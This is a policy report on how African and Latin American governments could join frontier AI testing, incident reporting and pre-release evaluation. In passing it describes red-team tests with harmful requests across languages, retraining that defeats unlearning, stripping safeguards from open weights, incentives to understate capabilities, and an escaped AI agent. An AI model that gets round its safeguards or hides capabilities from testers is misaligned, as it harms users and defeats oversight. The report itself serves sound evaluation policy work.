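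METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. The tasks come from software work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The slowest rate that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives is a doubling every seven months. Dividing ten months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings:

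- At 3.6 months: 2^(10 / 3.6) ≈ 6.9
- At seven months: 2^(10 / 7) ≈ 2.7

Suppose the best model in July 2026 could finish a task that takes an expert one working day. By May 2027 the best model could finish a task of almost seven working days at METR's rate, or of just under three at the slower rate. The same formula works for other intervals:

| Interval | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
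|---|---|---|---|
| Longest pre-release access for US agencies | 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Network meetings in San Diego and Seoul | 7 | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| First and second UN dialogues | 10 | 6.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Paris and Delhi summits | 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10% either way, task lengths grow by a factor of 5.8 to 8.5 between the dialogues.

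A task seven times as long is also not seven times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI, so models passed through that range easily. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Frontier models now work on much longer tasks, so this objection applies more to their past progress than to the next ten months.

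The sevenfold figure may overstate progress in messy everyday work. The best evidence for this is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The sevenfold figure is probably a better guide to progress in hacking, where success is as easy to recognize as in a benchmark.

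Publication takes more time. The Network presented its multilingual exercise in Paris in February 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published its page on the exercise on February 10. Japan's AI Safety Institute announced the full report in July, and the version by Vij and colleagues followed in January 2026. Google had replaced one of the two models in the exercise, Gemma 2, with Gemma 3 in March 2025, before the full report was announced.

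Suppose Ghana noticed a new kind of AI fraud just after the July 2026 dialogue, persuaded other governments in May 2027 to test for it, and waited five months for a full report, as readers did in 2025. Even without counting the time to design and run the test, the report would arrive in October 2027, 15 months after Ghana noticed the fraud. In those 15 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 18-fold at METR's rate and more than fourfold at the slower one.

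Rules could shorten much of this delay. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups report every six months, issue special reports on urgent topics and release drafts as soon as a group approved them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel instead reports yearly, with short briefs in between that get less scientific scrutiny. A yearly report is still fast for an international scientific body; the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years for each assessment.

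The diplomats move more slowly. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on September 8, two months after the session. The president of the General Assembly appointed their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on October 16, which left them six and a half months to prepare the second session.

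The new co-chairs also have a harder job. They must lead consultations on "common understandings" about priorities before the Global Digital Compact is reviewed in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The UN could appoint co-chairs earlier and keep a working group active between sessions at little cost, but a group that needs the consent of 193 governments might still agree on very little.

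### Who sees a model early and what testers can share

US agencies can have access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees, and the EU's AI Office normally gets a report by release day. Most other governments wait until the model is public.

Some secrecy protects everyone, such as withholding transcripts of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. A description of a software flaw is also dangerous until users install the patch. Test questions lose their value once models have trained on them, and the UN panel reports that evaluators increasingly keep the questions private.

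Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, points out that competition rewards developers for hiding what their systems can do. When a company refuses to give a ministry its test results, the ministry usually can't tell whether the company is trying to protect the public or its own sales.

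The danger varies a great deal with the type of information, so governments don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

| Information | Danger in sharing it | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, software and guides for annotators | Very little | Anyone |
| Failure rates by language and type of harm | Shows attackers where safeguards are weak | Regulators and ministries at once; the public after a fix |
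| Exact test questions | Developers may train on them | Testing institutes that agree to keep them private |
| Transcripts of successful attacks and details of unpatched flaws | Direct help to attackers | The developer and a few vetted testers |

Governments already share methods, which are the safest kind of information to share. In the Network's 2024 pilot, members documented how they ran the tests, compared approaches and tried the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. NIST's published account focuses on what they learned about testing rather than on the model's answers.

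Rules could allow failure rates and test questions to be shared, starting with the confidentiality agreements that the EU's AI Act already allows with foreign regulators. Institutes receiving the data would need money for secure storage and vetted staff. Access to models before release is a political matter. The US process is partly classified, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential weights or training methods. This objection does not apply to weights that a Chinese company has already published.

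### Why a leading state rarely asks first

If the United States included a Kenyan team in a 30-day test, it would lose some of that time, increase the risk of a leak and give another government a chance to object to the release. The benefit would go mostly to people in East Africa. Wilkinson and colleagues see the same incentive in treaty talks, where the United States has little reason to accept limits from abroad because it hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home.

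A leading state has more reason to coordinate when the danger can reach it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a US-China protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Washington and Beijing have no comparable reason to talk about a failure that affects only Quechua speakers.

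Smaller states have their own reasons to avoid a close partnership with one power. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) gives the example of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group. If its members relied on a single country's AI for critical infrastructure, that country would gain influence over their strategic choices. Using several suppliers gives a government alternatives. Turobov complains that Western officials mistake this strategy for indecision.

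But it makes frequent coordination harder. A government that wants to keep buying from both sides will hesitate to join one side's testing program, especially since the US State Department has said that a trusted partner cannot seriously take part in rival initiatives. Such a government may also have to divide its few specialists among several partners.

Dependence can also discourage honesty. If a health ministry finds a serious fault in a foreign model, publishing it could annoy the government that decides whether the ministry gets the next model or more chips. The UN panel refers to the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". After the US hold on Fable 5 and China's draft export controls, developers in both countries also have a reason to understate their models' abilities. Data center operators who rent out American chips have a reason not to ask too many questions about their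 customers.

Evidence for this effect is mostly indirect, because governments do not disclose that they have kept quiet about a fault. Wilkinson and colleagues find that anxiety about access has made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly, which is consistent with the effect.

Money can reduce the fear by paying for a tested open-weight model to keep in reserve. A ministry with that backup can more safely criticize its main supplier. Governments could also promise not to use AI incident reports in export decisions, much as aviation lets pilots report some mistakes confidentially so that others learn from them. This would depend on political change, because Washington and Beijing would have to keep the promise even when a report contained information their export officials wanted.

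### What it costs to take part

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that there were 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. A government can ignore most of them, but keeping up with the important ones is still demanding. Between mid-June and the end of July 2026, Kenya had reasons to send people to the G7 summit in France, the UN dialogue and the AI for Good summit in Geneva, the founding of WAICO in Shanghai and the Network's meeting in Seoul. Diplomats can speak at the Geneva events, but the Network's meeting requires people who can discuss technical details such as sample sizes.

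Nobody appears to publish figures on what these trips cost African and Latin American governments, how often visa problems keep delegates away or how many people each country sends. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Help for delegates from poor countries therefore depends largely on donors.

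Technical staff are scarce almost everywhere, including in most advanced economies, and the UN panel reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even well-funded institutes have little money compared with the industry. The UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute in 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the institute's yearly budget in a little over an hour. Most of that investment buys chips and buildings, but the companies can also outbid governments for engineers.

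Useful tests can still be run quickly on ordinary hardware. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Translation, answering and grading took about two hours on one consumer computer. On the 75 requests that the model could attempt in all six languages, it gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3%) were unsafe. In Swahili, eight of 75 were unsafe (10.7%).

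The sample is small, and AI models did the translation and grading, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test provides little evidence about frontier models. But a Kenyan team could choose the models and define the measures in such a test. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya had done neither in the Network's multilingual exercise.

Language affects international meetings as well as AI models. The UN's six official languages include Arabic, French and Spanish, but not Portuguese, Kiswahili or Amharic, so a Mozambican official may have to negotiate in a third language. Much of the technical literature is in English, and the UN panel finds that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking places, so the research under discussion may be about American office workers.

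Short mandates waste some of the expertise that governments do build. Members of the UN panel serve for three years, while the dialogue changes co-chairs after every session and has a mandate for only one more session. Longer terms would cost almost nothing. Donors can pay for interpreters, travel and salaries, which makes capacity the easiest obstacle for them to reduce. But even a large, well-paid team in Maputo would need a developer's permission to examine a closed model before release.

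### The argument that cooperation will follow a crisis

In a paper published in March 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the economics and politics of AI make binding global coordination close to impossible, and that better summits cannot fix this. They think durable rules will probably come only after a disaster makes inaction untenable. They expect such a disaster to speed up decisions, make them harder to block and briefly concentrate authority.

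Crises in other fields have pushed governments to act. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to international conventions that Cold War distrust had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, governments strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. But a shared crisis does not guarantee coordination. The COVID-19 pandemic affected the whole world, and countries still responded separately.

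The opportunity a crisis creates ends as attention moves on, and those who have prepared write the new rules. In their account, the outcome depends on whether people see the crisis as a shared problem and accept the authority of whoever takes charge, whether institutions for cooperation already exist, and whether the main powers' interests align. They do not claim that crises are desirable or reliably produce good rules.

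The role of existing institutions weakens the claim that cooperation has to wait for a crisis. Chatham House attributes the success of nuclear talks after Chernobyl partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments a place to negotiate. Governments had founded the agency in 1957, before any reactor disaster on that scale. The cases also can't show how often crises lead to cooperation, because they are only a few selected, well-known examples.

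### The argument that institutions can converge without one authority

Turobov reaches a more hopeful conclusion from 1,041 policy documents that international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union, produced over a decade. These bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers, although the research team had expected to find rival blocs.

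Regional organizations pursue priorities such as transparency in different ways. APEC relies on human officials to make the final decision. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov considers these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest a decision. Governments could therefore cooperate without identical laws or a single global regulator. If a quarrel between two powers blocked one organization, work could continue in the others.

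Turobov also expects this kind of agreement to last longer than a treaty, because each institution reached it in response to its own problems. The pandemic is also evidence for this kind of agreement, because governments used AI systems within months, learned from them and then wrote the lessons into rules.

The weak point is inferring results from documents, since a policy can promise people an explanation without anyone in Lusaka getting one. Equivalence is also harder to establish for tests of frontier models than for transparency rules. Two institutes can test whether a model helps hackers and reach different conclusions because they chose different benchmarks. In the Network's cybersecurity exercise, the choice of benchmark had a large effect on the score. Before one institute can rely on the other's result, the two need a common method or access to each other's logs.

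### Both arguments after the events of 2026

The break-ins by American models in mid-2026 were a small-scale version of the crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind. The EU demanded documents in August, the US-China incident channel followed in September, and the Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's appeal came in November. However, neither the US nor China has publicly linked the channel to the break-ins.

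The order of these responses supports the point about preparation. The EU could act first because its powers over AI models had taken effect that month, while the UN could only ask governments to start negotiating. The US-China channel gives no other country a right to a warning, which shows that when a crisis concentrates authority, the countries that hold it benefit.

The main prediction remains untested, because the break-ins did far less damage than Chernobyl or the financial crisis. It is also hard to disprove, since supporters can always explain a weak government response by saying the incident wasn't serious enough. And some cooperation came without a disaster. The Network finished its guide to automated evaluations in July 2026 with American participation, even while Washington was rejecting global governance of AI. This is a good example of the limited coordination in narrow technical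 fields that Wilkinson and colleagues allow for.

There is also evidence of convergence. GCSP finds that governments with very different politics worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both use about 10^26 training operations as a reference point for the most powerful systems, ten times the EU's threshold. However, GCSP wrongly lists Brazil among the countries that have passed AI laws, when Brazil's bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies.

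The rival groupings of 2026 are harder to explain with Turobov's argument, because their goals overlap. WAICO and Pax Silica each aim to widen the use of AI, for example, but the State Department's conditions discourage countries from working with both.

Even if countries adopt similar rules on incident reports, they may not share the reports. The EU's code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law allows about 72 hours, according to GCSP, and California and China also require reports of serious incidents. The authorities could agree on one form fairly easily, and Ghana could adopt it. But those rules don't require a company that reports a breach to EU or New York authorities to tell Ghana's government too, and the officials who receive the report would still have to decide to pass it on.

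## Forms of partnership proposed by the end of 2026, and the evidence for each

Researchers and officials have proposed five forms of partnership that would give African and Latin American governments earlier or more frequent contact with the people who build and test frontier models. None exists in full, so the evidence comes from partial versions, other fields and a few small experiments.

### An illustration: safeguards that fail in Kiswahili

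This case is hypothetical, but its institutions and rules are real. A Chinese company publishes the weights of a new model on a Monday. By Friday, an institute in Nairobi has tested it with 100 harmful requests in both English and Kiswahili. The model helps with three in English and 30 in Kiswahili, including one about taking over other people's mobile-money accounts.

The institute can tell several people, but hardly any of them have to act:

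- The developer can correct its next version, but no rule obliges it to answer a letter from Nairobi.
- Kenyan companies that use the model can add a filter or switch to another model. This is the quickest protection, but the institute first has to find them.
- Other members of the Network can repeat the test, though the Network has no procedure for warnings. An institute in São Paulo with the same finding in Portuguese would not have this option, because Brazil is not a member.
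- The EU's AI Office may listen. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes a route in the EU's code of practice for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents to the company or the Office. But the route is for incidents, and a test has not harmed anyone. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories either.
- The US-China incident channel is open only to the two governments.

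The institute would probably publish a report, and the developer might fix the fault in its next version, but start-ups in Nairobi could keep running the copy they already have. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to an open-weight model work only if its users choose to adopt them.

A fix would mainly protect ordinary users and make casual misuse harder. It would not stop a skilled criminal, who can strip out the safeguards in any language.

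### Joint testing in which every institute runs part of the test

Adan and colleagues drew five conditions for joint testing from their study of the Network and checked Kenya's part in the 2025 exercise on AI agents against each.

| Question | Condition | Kenya in the agentic exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the harms, tasks and scoring? | Each participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote fraud tasks but did not lead a strand or set the scoring |
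| Who controls the computing power and model access? | Each participant gets both directly, not only through the lead institute's platform | Not met |
| On what terms, and for how long? | Participants have written terms that last several years | Not shown in the public record |
| Is the test rigorous and suited to the place? | Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks the AI judges in every language | Partly met: the tasks were local, but the judges did badly in Kiswahili |
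| Can participants publish and continue? | They can release their own results and go on using the data and tools they contributed | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the test |

The institutes that lead an exercise would supply model access, computing time and engineers. Kenya, or a newcomer such as Brazil or Chile, would supply knowledge of local languages and harms, and staff to run its own tests. The Network could start by letting Kenya lead one strand of its next exercise, perhaps on mobile-money fraud, using an open-weight model that Kenya runs on rented chips.

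No exercise has met all five conditions, so there is no direct evidence yet that meeting them produces better results, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. In the agentic exercise that Adan and colleagues studied, three institutes that did not lead it both designed new parts and ran models, so letting participants run tests is practical.

The main danger is that the results stop being comparable. If each institute decides which harms to test and how to score them, nobody can tell whether a model is safer in Portuguese than in Kiswahili. A common set of questions, plus a local set that each institute scores by its own rules, would avoid most of this problem.

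The conditions may also be too demanding. Adan and colleagues compared African projects with AEF-1, a published list of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented every condition, and the researchers concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Lead institutes might therefore invite fewer partners. The researchers answer that invitations on the old terms would not help much, because extra resources don't give an evaluator control over what to test.

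In the illustration, the Nairobi institute would already have the tools and the right to publish, and other members could confirm its finding quickly, but it would still find the fault only after the model's release. None of the African benchmarking projects in the study had documented access to a model before its developer released it.

### Regional evaluation centres with their own computers

When a joint exercise ends, a team without its own computers has to wait for the next one. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on resources that were available only for a limited time.

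Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose a permanent African AI safety institute. It would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They also propose benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum could negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a UN framework of regional hubs with shared computing power and a voluntary trust fund. This framework could also serve Latin America.

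The host region would supply staff, languages and a legal mandate, and donors would pay for much of the rest. Neither proposal gives a budget for a centre, but published figures allow a rough estimate:

1. Existing AI safety institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026).
2. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running the model takes some spare memory, so assume six servers with eight chips each, or 48 chips.
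3. Running them all year takes 48 × 8,760 = 420,480 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $1.3 million.
4. One centre would therefore cost $10 million to $11.3 million a year, depending on whether the average budget already includes computing. A centre in each region would cost $20 million to $23 million.

This is roughly 2% to 6% of what the UN's advisory body thought the world should spend each year on AI capacity-building. If the African Union's members split the cost of one centre equally, each would pay about $200,000 a year. The 1.5 million chip-hours that Italian partners awarded in Nairobi in February 2026 equal more than three and a half years of continuous use of the 48 chips.

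The average is a rough guide because budgets vary widely. The UK, for example, committed £50 million a year to its institute. Salaries in Nairobi or São Paulo are lower than in London, but a centre would have to compete with foreign employers for its best engineers.

Giving Kenya's institute dedicated computers would be the cheapest way to begin, since the institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. In Latin America, the universities behind Latam-GPT could start with computing time in Brazil.

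A shared centre makes sense partly because few countries could staff their own. Segun and colleagues cite an index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The data end in November 2023, so the number has probably risen. There is also evidence that small African teams can do rigorous work on modest budgets, but no regional centre has yet tested a frontier model.

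A centre could also test the wrong things. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* argues that existing institutes focus on frontier dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and their mandates leave out the AI systems already in use in poorer countries. A centre that copied those institutes might never examine a faulty welfare or credit system in Lusaka. It would have to do some of both kinds of testing, because testing only local systems would teach it little about the models underneath them.

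Segun and colleagues also want an early warning system that would look for deepfakes and incendiary messages on social media, messaging services and radio. This is riskier than a centre for testing models, which doesn't need to monitor political speech, because some governments could use the system against their critics. The same paper describes activists' fears about facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda.

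The harder objection is that a centre with its own computers may still lack permission to examine a closed model before release. Its supporters can reply that it would have enough work testing open-weight models, and that a forum negotiating for 55 countries is more likely to get access than Kenya alone. The first point is convincing, but the second depends on 55 governments agreeing on what to ask for.

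With a regional centre, the Nairobi institute could test the new model in Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba as well as Kiswahili, and repeat the tests on every later version. A centre in São Paulo could do the same in Spanish, Portuguese and Quechua.

### Incident reporting beyond the US-China channel

A wider reporting system could let countries that never test models learn about dangerous failures. The UN's advisory body wanted governments to use the UN dialogue to share information on serious incidents, and the Secretary-General's call for a global framework has revived interest in the idea.

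Most proposals build on existing institutions. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, notes that the ITU already helps countries set up computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. It suggests extending that work to AI failures that aren't cyberattacks. African countries also have such teams, which could start by each naming one person for AI and all using the same reporting form. The teams would supply local reports, and developers would supply logs, explanations and fixes.

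The legal basis is weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) checks for four parts of a duty to report serious incidents: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no such duty, and the other half have incomplete ones. The study counts 45 AI governance provisions in Australia and 44 in the UK, two of the most active members of the Network, but only two in each country cover serious incidents.

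*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a similar checklist, which covers whether there is an official channel, a duty to report, coverage of near misses, a formal way to share information and a public record of actual cases. Judging by what the US and Chinese governments have published, their channel would meet only the first criterion. The Associated Press reported that the two governments also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If officials treat AI alerts as part of that work, they will be reluctant to open the channel to others.

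*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to design a wider system. It sets out eight criteria for sorting incidents and tests them on ten cases. Five cases warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up slowly.

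The researchers borrowed several ideas from other fields:

| Field | Rule | Use for AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Governments report diseases such as smallpox immediately, however few the cases | Report stolen weights or help with biological weapons before anyone dies | A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but nobody has an agreed test for loss of control |
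| Finance | Firms combine small computer failures that have the same cause | Combine complaints about one model from several countries | A bank knows which systems it runs, while nobody knows who runs each open-weight copy |
| Aviation | Investigators study near misses without assigning blame | Learn from failures that did no damage | An aircraft carries a flight recorder, while a private copy of a model may keep no logs |

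Some AI harms have no clear start or end. By OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible mental health emergencies. Requiring an alert whenever such harm occurred would produce alerts constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest sending alerts only when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. But banks first agreed on categories and reported them consistently, which AI companies do not yet do.

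The Nairobi finding could also go unreported because the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues cover near misses, but they treat escalation as a question for models already in use. A weak safeguard found in a test has caused neither an incident nor a near miss, so a common form should have a box for dangerous test results.

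With such a form, the institute could send one warning to response teams in Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda, where people also use Kiswahili. If minor frauds in three countries then involved the same model, someone could connect them.

The system could fail if governments send too many trivial reports or hide embarrassing ones. Published details could also help attackers. Sorting cases into three levels reduces the problem of trivial reports, and limiting technical details to response teams reduces the risk of helping attackers. There is no good solution when a government stays silent, though companies and researchers could report to the same system.

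### Shared standards and mutual recognition of test results

If Kenya has properly tested a model, Tanzania shouldn't have to repeat the work. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes the aim as making a test done in Nairobi equally valid in New York.

Two institutes may currently mean different things by "risk". The ITU finds that the vocabularies of the main standards bodies overlap only partly, which makes results hard to compare across borders. It suggests mapping the terms into one open glossary for those bodies to check. Camelli and de Mooij go further and propose a UN mechanism that would set minimum documentation requirements and provide templates for mutual recognition agreements. Standards bodies would supply the technical content, and each government would keep its own laws.

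Brazil may get a legal basis for this before most countries, because its AI bill would let regulators recognize assessments from abroad. Institutes in Nairobi and São Paulo could run a small trial without waiting for Brazil's Congress to pass the bill. They could test the same open-weight model files with the same questions, exchange logs and check how closely their scores agree. For most of the steps, they could both follow the Network's 2026 guide.

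*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) makes the main argument that governments can coordinate on AI governance without identical rules. It identifies different methods that serve the same purpose in 327 documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. To reduce bias, for example, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes and the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures.

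The four organizations share ten priorities, which include education, gender equality and climate policy but not model testing. This overlap is encouraging for broad policy, but it provides little support for countries recognizing each other's test results. A sandbox and a dataset may both reduce bias, but neither produces a score that another country can use.

Recognition can also spread mistakes. If one institute uses a weak test and ten governments accept the result, all ten will have the same false confidence. Developers could take their models to the most lenient institute. The ITU warns that models now change weekly, so a yearly certificate soon goes out of date. A government could limit these problems by recognizing a result only for the exact version tested, for a few months, and only if the institute shares its logs. This works best for open-weight models, whose files don't change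 unless someone edits them.

Camelli and de Mooij argue that fields such as climate and health advanced only when governments gathered scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes. They propose a similar "roadmap" for AI over about two years. The comparison is weak for testing methods, which can become outdated while diplomats negotiate. The UN designed its AI dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate texts, so governments would also first have to change its role. Camelli and de Mooij expect resistance from supporters of existing efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process, and reply that the UN would link these efforts rather than replace them.

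Mutual recognition would spread the Nairobi result faster than any other form of partnership. Ministries in Dar es Salaam and Kampala could act on it without their own laboratories. A result from São Paulo could help Angola and Mozambique, which also use Portuguese, but they would have to check local expressions and scams.

### Notice and joint testing before a major open-weight release

The Nairobi finding would be most useful before the weights are public, while the developer can still retrain the model for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether open-weight models should face stricter testing before release or get special exemptions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers, with wider release for models shown to be safe enough.

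The most detailed proposal comes from Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They would sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers would publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and withhold red ones.

One cited example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in a controlled setting, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Adding an institute in Nairobi or São Paulo to those partners would be a modest extension of this process, and Z.AI could offer it for its next major model. Z.AI would give the institutes early access, and they would contribute their knowledge of local languages and scams and report their findings quickly.

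The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 shows that the schedule is feasible. American and British testers published their assessment a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. An institute with its questions ready could test a model in Kiswahili in the same amount of time.

OpenAI also tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to bioweapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Each developer in turn can use such a result to argue that its own release adds little danger, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases add up.

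A test before release can also mislead, because a model may refuse every harmful request in Kiswahili and then comply after a little retraining. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They therefore want developers to attack their own models before release and measure what a skilled criminal could get from them. They also report that removing dangerous material from the training data works better than making a model forget it, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

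The scheme depends heavily on the developer's good faith, since the company chooses the zone and the testers. Z.AI also has a commercial interest in showing that companies can manage the risks of open weights themselves. A rival that skips the tests can release first. A delay also harms African and Latin American users, because many of them rely on open-weight models they can run cheaply.

Tse and colleagues answer the last objection by scaling the checks to the model's capability. They want outside audits for models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for models that equal them, and lighter checks for models well below them. A small translation model from a university in Accra, for example, would face almost no delay.

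### Which powers could join

| Form | United States | EU | China | Could it work without one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Yes, through the Network, though it skipped the 2025 exercise on agents | Already takes part | Not in the Network, but could work through its own evaluation initiative | Yes, for open-weight models |
| Regional centres | Possibly as a funder, with conditions | Yes, with money and computing time | Yes, through WAICO or directly | Yes, without any one of the three |
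| Wider incident reporting | Unlikely under the UN; could pass on individual warnings | Yes, with confidentiality agreements | Favors the UN, but has not offered to share alerts | Partly; the missing power's developers might not report |
| Mutual recognition | Possible for technical methods | Possible, but its own standards are late | Possible through international standards bodies | Yes, among countries that agree |
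| Notice before open-weight release | Companies could volunteer | Could share what it learns from developers, with an agreement | Essential, because its companies lead in open weights | Without the US or the EU, yes; without China, it would miss the strongest models |

Joint testing and regional centres are the easiest to start, because Kenya and Brazil need no one's permission to test a published model. Who funds a centre still matters. If it had both European and Chinese computers, either side would find it harder to shut down. But the US State Department's conditions for Pax Silica could make Chile or Costa Rica hesitate to use it.

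Wider incident reporting would suffer most if the United States did not take part. A register that response teams fill in themselves would still record frauds and failures in hospitals. But it would be much less likely to receive early reports of an escaped AI agent in an American laboratory unless companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic extended their promises under the Paris Call to more countries.

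Notice before release looks politically difficult, but the language part could be fairly easy. China's draft export controls do not cover access through an API, so a Chinese company could let testers in Nairobi use a model on the company's servers without sending the weights abroad. African and Latin American governments could also ask the United States and China to cover widely spoken languages in their planned exchange of testing methods.
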